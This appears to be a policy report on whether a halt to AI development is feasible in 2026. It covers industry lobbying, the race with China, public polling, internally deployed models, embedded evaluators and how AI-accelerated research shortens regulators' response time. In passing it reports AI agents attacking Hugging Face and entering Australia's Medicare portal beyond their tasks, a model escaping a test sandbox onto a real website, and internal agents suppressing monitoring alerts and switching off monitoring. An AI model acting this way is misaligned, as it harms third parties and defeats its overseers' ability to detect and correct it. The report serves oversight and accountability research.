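### Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies and their investors can use some of their wealth to make a halt less likely. Barnett argues that the people who lead AI companies tend to believe most strongly in AI's benefits, and that they expect large personal rewards from continuing to develop it. He also worries that companies will use their own models to persuade the public, and mentions an AI company that apparently paid for an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics.

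Most of the known campaign money in 2026 went through super PACs, American groups that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network that wants light regulation, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 by its own account. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The network spent at least $54 million on the midterms, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, which favours stricter rules and has Amodei among its funders, spent more than $63 million.

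Forty-one of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won, but many of them held safe seats. Ten of Public First's 17 won, including Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado. The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a New York seat in June, where Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the author of the state's AI law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. He said the spending against him had drawn more attention to AI as an issue.

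The industry network then became more cautious. Only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis of official records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Employees who have less power over research because of automation can apparently still influence their managers' political activity.

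Neither network campaigned for a halt. Both promote AI but disagree about how strictly to regulate it. The companies also lobby directly. According to Axios, Bores told his followers that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts while its leaders warned the public about the dangers of their technology. The industry has spent money against Bores, so he is hardly a neutral source.

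Opponents of regulation can block it without winning many elections, because a bill must pass both houses of Congress and survive a possible veto, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, made this point after the election. These requirements protect current law, which allows AI development to continue. Barnett classes company influence as reversible, but reversing it may take several elections.

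### The fear of losing to China

Bessent said that America cannot pause AI development because China won't, and added, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters." This argument also protects the industry's economic interests, because it lets politicians who would never defend a chipmaker's share price oppose a pause in order to keep a lead over China.

The argument that competitors would overtake a country that halts is strongest against a long halt by the United States alone. If Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind, as ChinaTalk estimated, an American halt of two years would very probably give them the lead. Customers might also switch to Chinese models. The developer platform Vercel found that open models, many of them Chinese, handled more than half of its text traffic in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of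 the money spent there, so developers were using open models for large volumes of cheap work and paying for Claude when quality mattered. If the best American models stopped improving, their quality advantage would shrink. The United States would then bear the economic losses of a halt while the dangerous work continued elsewhere.

A joint halt would avoid this problem because both countries would stop. Bessent predicts that China would refuse, but the administration opposes any slowdown and has had little reason to find out. Barnett thinks a deal is possible in principle because the United States and China dominate both AI development and world politics, and each could bring in its allies. He adds that this could change, since more countries may learn to build advanced AI and fewer may align with either power. A war between the two would make negotiations impossible and push both to develop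 AI faster. Waiting for a better moment to approach China is therefore also risky.

The argument for keeping an American lead over China assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will control it. If nobody can control it, the lead is worth much less, as in Carlsmith's example of two countries that would both be safer if neither built it. People who think the systems will be controllable have good reason to worry about who builds them first. Much of the disagreement over China therefore comes from disagreement about how dangerous the technology is.

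American voters seem less worried about China than their government is. In the September AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while just under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

### Public concern

Dependence raises the price of a halt, but the public may become willing to pay a higher price. Concern was already widespread by the time of the elections, when polls asked about it in several ways:

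| Poll | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | Whether AI is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64%, 27% and 8% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, reported in November 2026 | US citizens | Whether technology companies have done enough to prevent harm to society | 73% said they had not |
| Reuters/Ipsos, reported in November 2026 | US voters | Whether AI threatens American workers | 84% said it does |
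| NBC exit poll, 3 November 2026 | Voters in the midterms | Whether AI will do society more harm or more good | Two-thirds said more harm |

None of these questions mentions a cost. In the AP-NORC poll, most adults also called economic growth highly important, and a halt might force them to choose. According to HR NEWS, voters don't yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their vote. The public has strong opinions about AI but may not be willing to lose a large part of their savings for them.

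Replacing workers with AI can increase both dependence on the technology and opposition to it. Employers would find it expensive to go back, and the people who lost their jobs may vote for candidates who promise to stop AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could imagine a line of self-driving trucks running day and night along his motorway. A worker in his position who owned no AI shares would gain little from a rise in their price.

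Barnett expects public support for AI to grow if it produces medical breakthroughs or takes over dangerous work, and to shrink if it causes job losses or is misused. It is uncertain whether the benefits or the harms will come first. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face can change opinion within weeks, while economic dependence on AI builds up over years and persists after news coverage ends.

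People have already acted on some of these concerns. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, and dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against technology companies. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor and then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. But HR NEWS attributes the opposition to data centres more to electricity bills than to fear of AI. Concern about bills could lead to a ban on new data centres without limiting what companies do in existing ones.

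### Which force is winning

So far the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's revenue and contracts suggest that dependence on AI grew enormously in a year, while concern about AI grew enough to frighten investors and make the industry's political donors more careful. Neither trend has been tested yet, because nobody has asked the public to accept the economic losses of a halt.

To measure public willingness more directly, pollsters could ask people every year whether they would support an international halt if it cut the value of their pension by 10%. If support fell as more people came to own AI shares or use AI at work, that would suggest that economic dependence was making a halt politically harder.

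The new Congress will provide another test of whether concern about AI outweighs the economy's dependence on it. A bill that limited automated AI research and won enough Republican votes to pass the Senate would suggest that it does, especially if two-thirds of both houses voted to override a veto. A law that only required companies to publish more information would be much weaker evidence, because it would cost the industry little.

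Company accounts may give the earliest warning that a halt is becoming harder. As a listed company, Anthropic has to report its finances every quarter, so outsiders can compare the compute payments it cannot cancel with its annual revenue. The company would find a halt harder to survive if those payments grew faster than revenue, and easier if revenue caught up and older models brought in more of it.

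On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to make its models safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company did delay its next pretraining run, but it did so while its products were still selling and its shares had just soared. The promise will be harder to keep after a bad quarter, when a new model would bring customers back.

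## What outsiders can see of systems used inside AI companies

Outsiders can judge whether Amodei keeps that promise only if they know what Anthropic's best models can do and how its staff use them. A government would need the same information to decide whether to order a halt. The public learns most of what it knows about a model after its release, when customers, journalists, academics and competitors can try it. Outsiders can't try a model that a company uses only for its own work.

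### Why companies keep their best models inside

A company can start using a new model internally as soon as training ends, but before releasing it, staff have to test it, add filters that block harmful requests and find enough chips to serve customers. The internal version may be more capable than the one customers get. Kwon and Casper (*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, 2026) point out that staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Inside the company, a model may also read private code, launch training runs and direct other AI systems.

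Automated research gives companies more reason to keep a model internal. Unlike a model that is only useful to customers, a model that can help build its successor is valuable to the company before its release, and releasing it would give competitors the same help. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests this as one possible reason why Anthropic had not released a model it calls Model 2. He adds that the model could be too dangerous to release, or specialised for Anthropic's own work.

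Anthropic's income depends on recent models, so it can't keep all its good models to itself for long. It could still sell its second-best model and keep the best one for research.

In April 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for safety risks, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that economic and strategic incentives could quickly increase the number of systems that companies use only internally. Its researchers acknowledged how little they knew about what companies were already doing. In the same month, Clymer, Duan and colleagues noted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the American and British AI institutes tested models only before public release. Neither institute could track the models that companies were using for research, so rapid progress inside a company could catch governments off guard.

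Clymer and colleagues also defined a company as having automated most of its research if losing its AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. Anthropic may already have passed this point. Its research staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI in March. If that figure is right, losing the AI would reduce their output by three-quarters, while laying off half the staff would reduce it by roughly half. The comparison would reverse only if the true gain were less than twofold.

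Clymer and colleagues argue that by that stage, a developer should still understand how its models are trained and tested, and should be able to detect agents that misuse its chips. They set a higher threshold for agents that could reach catastrophic abilities within about a year with little compute or human help. Before agents reach that threshold, they want developers to quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk, including from agents used only internally. They suggest that governments test internal models continuously and interview technical staff.

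### How far ahead the internal models are

Companies rarely publish the date when staff first used a model. Kwon and Casper observe that this date may not be well defined, because a company can keep retraining an internal model and connecting it to other systems without ever finalizing a version. The second column of the table therefore gives a date by which each model existed inside the company, though it may have existed earlier.

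| Model | Inside the company by | Outside testing or review | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | Unclear | Early versions, before release | August 2025 |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | March 2026 | 7 April 2026 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Early August 2026 | A pre-release version, date unclear | 3 September 2026 |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | 15 July 2026 | Between 12 August and 29 October | None by 5 November |
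| Anthropic's Model 4 | October 2026 | By 29 October | None by 5 November |

OpenAI described giving outside testers early versions of its models, with GPT-5 as an example, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added the result to its public chart on 8 May, a month after the model's release. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra, and its results came out on 28 September, 25 days after the model's release, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

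The dates for Anthropic's unreleased models come from METR's study of how much AI speeds up research at the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Model 2, which finished training in July, Model 3 (August to September) and Model 4 (September to October). METR also found an unreleased model from 2022, so Anthropic was not releasing some models well before it automated much of its research.

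Anthropic's August risk report, which covered events up to 15 July, included Model 2. The model scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can replace Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. The public therefore learned of Model 2 about a month after 15 July but still could not use it 113 days after that date.

Outsiders who only have public models can misjudge how fast AI is improving. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise a steady rate of progress. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that when unreleased models are included, Anthropic's results on a collection of benchmarks have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.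 Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 shortly before. METR estimates that the speed-up is about twofold but thinks it could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement.

A company's public account can also differ from what it tells an outside evaluator. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement was accurate, but readers could not tell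 from it how close Anthropic was to the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had been more critical of the previous risk report, from February, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The February report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that METR considered poorly framed. People who could read only the public version of either report had little way to find these weaknesses.

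### How long discovery takes

In 2026 OpenAI's agents reached two organisations unrelated to their tasks, and the Hugging Face case shows how slowly information can move even inside a company. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It told the public the next day, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

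The first independent account of the incident at OpenAI came on 26 August, 36 days after the company's announcement. The investigators were two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both non-profits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back, for six days in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they acknowledged was significantly worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these details come from the investigators.

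The second incident took longer to reach the authorities. OpenAI's agents gained access to Australia's Medicare portal, a government health website, on 18 June. OpenAI found out at some point in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. It took at least 44 of those days to discover the access and the remaining 10 to 40 to report it.

In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the attack before OpenAI had traced it. If an agent falsified an experiment or altered training data inside the company, there would be no outside victim to raise the alarm. The company would have to find the problem with its own monitoring, which can fail. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against the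 company on 16 November.

The lawsuit also suggests how much outsiders still don't know. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". His office subpoenaed OpenAI in September and said two months later that the company still had not answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). These are one side's allegations, and OpenAI replied that every major AI company has had such problems and that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. If Bonta is right that the questions went unanswered, even an official with legal power to demand answers may wait months for them.

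### What the law requires

Laws about products usually apply when a company sells something. Governments have extended some AI laws to models that companies use only internally, but mostly through reports that the companies write about themselves. Kwon and Casper compared the main laws in January 2026:

| Law | Does it cover internal use? | Regular reporting | Reporting of serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
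| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, if a company puts a system into service for its own use | A general safety framework; detailed model reports only when a model goes on the market | Throughout the model's life |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if the company uses the model "extensively" | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | Within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, on the same condition | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | Within 72 hours |

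Each of these laws leaves important decisions to the company. Neither state defines "extensively". Under the European code, a company must reassess a model when its abilities change materially, but the company decides which changes are material. The European act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper consider this exemption narrow, but a company might argue that it covers a model used only for AI research.

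New York's law requires developers to register, so officials know which companies to ask, while California's protects certain employees who report dangers. When Kwon and Casper compared the two laws, neither state had an independent way to check what companies reported. New York has since finalised its act, so some of its terms may have changed, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The comparison does not cover Illinois' SB 315.

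A quarterly summary may also be out of date by the time officials read it. Anthropic, for example, finished training three models between July and October. Kwon and Casper contrast these arrangements with nuclear power, where government inspectors work at the plants and can see monitoring data as it arrives. They also describe a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that would let officials demand a company's code, data and model weights. But officials could enforce it only after the company released a system, and they would first need to know which company to ask.

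Reporting deadlines would probably have done little to speed up the discovery of the Medicare incident. If the deadline runs from the day a company learns of an incident, a 72-hour rule would have shortened the 10 to 40 days OpenAI took to tell the government after learning of the incident, but not the 44 or more days before it knew.

The laws have still improved on the situation Clymer and colleagues described, in which no government had any way to track internal models. California now has a legal right to regular information about them. OpenAI has written a *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the California law and the European code. The framework covers the risk of losing control of AI as well as more familiar dangers such as cyberattacks.

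### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's embedded evaluators were a response to the limits of companies' reports about themselves, and Anthropic has gone furthest in putting the idea into practice. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can cut certain kinds of confidential information from what they publish but cannot veto their findings, and METR can publicly challenge the cuts.

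The evaluators may not share their work with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds the design of its models from the evaluators because they may also work for other companies, though it says it tries to share this information when a safety question really requires it.

METR's access is unusual. Anthropic has three levels of access, and SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews the company's work on biological risks, has the lowest and needs approval to publish. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. The two companies already run a joint business group, which gives Accenture a reason to be lenient. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial dealings with the companies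 they assess (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced four pilot projects:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI can withhold information and choose which staff the evaluators speak to |
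| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour are | It may not publish results about models used only internally |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's pilot is the longest of those with a published length. Six people will spend four months at OpenAI, and their work covers both models in training and models in internal use (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

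Transluce's six-week project was due to start in early December. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It accepts no payment from OpenAI and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee may be able to act on them, but the public will see results only for released models, which are the ones it already knows the most about.

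Critics of the pilots focused on the evaluators' lack of contact with ordinary staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said that employees tell outsiders what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

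The pilots also leave out part of what Amodei had in mind. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, a check that would matter most if companies agreed to slow down. He also reports criticism of the terms from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, apparently for improperly sharing information with outside collaborators. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make employees less willing to speak openly to an evaluator.

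The voluntary White House accord of 29 September requires much less access than Amodei proposed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia promised to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026)). OpenAI presents its pilots as part of its compliance. The companies' first deadlines fall at the end of the year, so the accord was not yet fully in operation in early December.

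Even with better access, outsiders would be limited by the tests themselves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to make sure test results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents working together. The Hugging Face attack involved such a group, and so does much of the research inside AI companies.

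### Was 2026 more open than earlier years?

Outsiders almost certainly learned more about internal systems in 2026 than in any earlier year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a METR pilot on the risks of agents they used internally, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic publicly disclosed Model 2 but kept it internal. It also let METR see training data and results for unreleased models and interview its researchers. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after identifying it. It also disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website during an outside firm's security test that should have had no internet connection.

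METR's pilot suggests that the gap between internal and public models was small early in 2026. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a machine-generated summary, all four companies confirmed that they had shared their best models. METR found none of these significantly more capable than the best models publicly known on 19 May. That comparison may understate the gap during the pilot, because the pilot ended on 16 March and companies had two more months to announce new models. Companies could also have left the pilot at any time without the public finding out.

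Most of the disclosures came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both had embarrassing incidents and needed to restore trust. Outsiders know less about what Google, Meta and SpaceXAI do with their best internal models. Companies might also voluntarily disclose less again when they have bad news that nobody else has discovered.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its conclusions about research at Anthropic, but the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that they make METR's work harder to check but said that publishing exactly what was speeding up the research could show other companies how to go faster.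 This is a good reason to withhold the evidence, but it would also suit a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny.

Officials could read the evidence confidentially, without competitors learning from it. But California receives only summaries, and the embedded evaluators report to the companies and the public. A government considering a halt would therefore have to rely on METR's statement that Anthropic's research has sped up, or demand the evidence and wait for it.

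## Time to decide when AI speeds up AI research

If a government demands evidence from a company and receives it three months later, officials learn what the company's models could do three months ago. This delay matters more the faster the models improve. If AI systems are speeding up AI research, officials have less time to notice a dangerous development and stop it, even if their own procedures take as long as before. Toner and colleagues count this loss of time as a separate danger from the loss of human understanding that automation also brings. Participants in their workshop broadly agreed that a rapid acceleration was possible but disagreed about how likely it was. An acceleration could also happen secretly inside a company, with few visible effects until the new systems started operating outside it.

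### How automation uses up the time

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel, day and night, as long as there was compute to run them. A safety team that meets once a week might then have to consider several rounds of experiments at each meeting instead of one, with each round building on the last.

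New models also arrive faster than outsiders can assess the old ones. METR started its study of Anthropic on 12 August and published it 85 days later, on 5 November. Anthropic appears to have finished training two more models in that time. Fist and Khan can't rule out that jumps as large as the one Claude Mythos made in hacking ability will eventually come every week or even every day.

People also see the work later. A manager can question a human researcher's plan before the work begins, but a person supervising hundreds of agents mostly sees what they have already done. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a scale of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. He places Anthropic on the third step, where people intervene only when something looks wrong, and says it is pushing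 towards the fourth, where Claude starts most of the agents itself. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code anymore. Late objections are much more expensive to act on than early ones, because if a flaw gets into a trained model, the company may have to retrain the model to remove it.

### Counting the delay in doublings

The same delay does more damage when models are improving quickly. One way to express this is to divide the response lag *L* by the time *D* in which capability doubles:

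*n* = *L* / *D*

The result, *n*, is the number of times capability doubles before a decision takes effect, so capability grows by a factor of 2ⁿ in the meantime.

The usual measure of capability for this purpose is the time horizon, which is METR's estimate of how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

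The table applies the formula to three delays. The first is the time OpenAI took to tell the Australian government that OpenAI's agents had got into the Medicare portal. The second is the time between the cut-off date of Anthropic's August risk report and the date METR published its view of the models in that report.

| Delay | Length | Doublings at four months | At two months | At one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
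| OpenAI's notice to Australia | 84 days | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| METR's view of Anthropic's July models | 113 days | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| A law signed in July 2026 whose audits start in 2028 | About 18 months | 4.5 | 9 | 18 |

At the current pace, time horizons grow by about 60% during an 84-day delay. With a one-month doubling time, they would grow nearly sevenfold. The law does badly even at the current pace, because time horizons would go through 4.5 doublings between its signing and the first audits, growing about 23-fold. If the best model could do two days of skilled work when the law was signed, the first auditors would be examining one that could do about nine weeks of it.

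Even these figures are too low if progress is accelerating. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Eighteen months would then contain 5.7 doublings, or more than ten if each took 20% less time. Acceleration affects slow procedures most because it has more time to build up.

These are doublings of capability, and danger may not grow at the same rate. A model could double its time horizon on programming tasks without getting better at designing a virus, or a small improvement could let it defeat a particular security system. The harm also depends on who can use the model and whether it follows instructions. In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That is 1.5 to 3 doublings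 at the current pace. An 84-day delay would fit inside that period, but audits starting in 2028 would come after it. His estimate is a personal judgement, but officials need a direct estimate of danger like this as well as a count of doublings.

Doublings also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This casts more doubt on the older part of METR's trend than on recent doublings, because METR's assumption roughly holds for longer tasks.

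### Evidence that progress is speeding up

Even a time horizon that doubles every four months is evidence of acceleration only if the doubling time is falling. It has fallen over the long run. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at about 196 days for the whole period since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. An 84-day delay therefore spanned 0.4 doublings at the longer-run pace and 0.9 at the more recent one.

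These estimates have become less reliable as models have improved. In March METR corrected its method, cutting its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), describes these capabilities as also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

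Anthropic's test of how much its models can speed up training code gives a similar result. The speedup rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in 11 months, which is just over four doublings, or one every 2.7 months. The test compares models on the same kind of work, but the task is unusually easy for a computer to check, and the test covers only one company's models.

METR's study of Anthropic is the strongest evidence because METR staff saw data on unreleased models. METR estimated a roughly twofold speed-up. Infobae reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and that it attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the total speed-up was twofold, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times its old rate. METR considers the 80% figure very uncertain.

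Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly used the models as assistants. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them quickly and individual productivity differs from the company's overall output. The estimate could still be compatible with a twofold overall speedup, which by Amdahl's law would result from making 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaving the rest unchanged.

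Estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic have risen quickly. According to thezvi, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year. Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5 then put it at 1.5 times or more, and the estimate has since reached 1.9, partly because the calculation now includes newer models. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

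### Evidence against a lasting acceleration

The low end of METR's range is only 1.3, and the period it used for comparison may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's public report in August had also put the speed-up below two. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research (ETV Bharat). Nobody has yet shown that a twofold speed-up has lasted, because the acceleration is only about a year old.

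Public models showed less of a speed-up. As of August 2026, the Epoch Capabilities Index showed none recently, according to Fist and Khan. Unreleased models could explain the difference, but outsiders can't check this.

Tests may also exaggerate how useful the models are at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI data on tasks its staff gave to AI. The length of tasks that AI could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer, while real work is messier. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published anything comparable, so his findings don't contradict METR's about that company, but they weaken the case for applying a four-month doubling time to AI research in general.

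A company can also speed up its research without starting a self-sustaining process. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies have not yet started one. Their estimate is based on recent trends, in which research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have each roughly tripled every year. To keep progress going with no new people or chips, each tripling of efficiency would have to produce models that tripled research effort. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch index, so each point would need to raise research productivity by about 15%.

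The estimate of 9% per point assumes that models gave Anthropic's engineers no benefit in early 2025 and a fourfold benefit by the time of Mythos Preview, 16 points later. At that rate, a gain of seven points multiplies research effort by about 1.9, well short of three. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the actual shortfall is probably larger.

More recent surveys suggest otherwise. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's staff claimed productivity gains in October that were double those they had claimed for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a doubling would meet the threshold if the newer AI model were less than about 4.5 index points ahead of Mythos 5. But the gain must be in total research effort, including the contribution of experiments, and these surveys only measured how productive people felt.

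Progress could also speed up for a while and then slow down. Suppose two parts of a training run each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that part's compute to a tenth, the total falls to 55% of what it was, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that part needed no compute, efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also report OpenAI's claim that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. A share can't grow at that rate for long, so any acceleration that depends on that growth should eventually fade.

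Human review may be another limit, and Anthropic's engineers already struggle to keep up with it. Bodkin and colleagues found that code in leading open-source AI projects grew while human review comments per line fell, and that comments were much rarer still on code from automated accounts. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which programmers who used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well and did not save a significant amount of time on average.

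A shortage of reviewers does not guarantee that AI research will slow down. If companies insist on careful review, they will slow down and outsiders will have more time to decide and act. But companies can also review less, which lets research go faster while people understand it less. The open-source data suggest that reviewers are already giving each line of code less attention. An OpenAI researcher who writes under the name roon said that staff had "no choice" but to ask one copy of Astra to read another's output.

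The evidence supports a speed-up at Anthropic on tasks that are easy to check, though its size is uncertain. The evidence that research has begun to accelerate by itself is much weaker. Officials can conclude that an 18-month delay is too long without settling that second question, because 4.5 doublings pass in that time even if the pace doesn't increase.

### Measuring automation directly

Better data would help officials estimate how much time they have. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far companies have automated AI research and its effects. Some track speed, such as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score. Others track how much of the work AI does, such as the share of research spending that goes to compute or the list of actions AI may take without human approval.

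The measures of oversight are the most relevant to a halt. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight research needs and the oversight people carry out. Automation could narrow the gap, since AI agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them constantly, which it could not reasonably do to its staff. But faster research could widen it, because there would be more decisions to check and the stakes of each one may be higher. A company could test its oversight by instructing a model to sabotage experiments in a controlled setting and counting how often its monitors noticed. It could also record how many faults reviewers missed.

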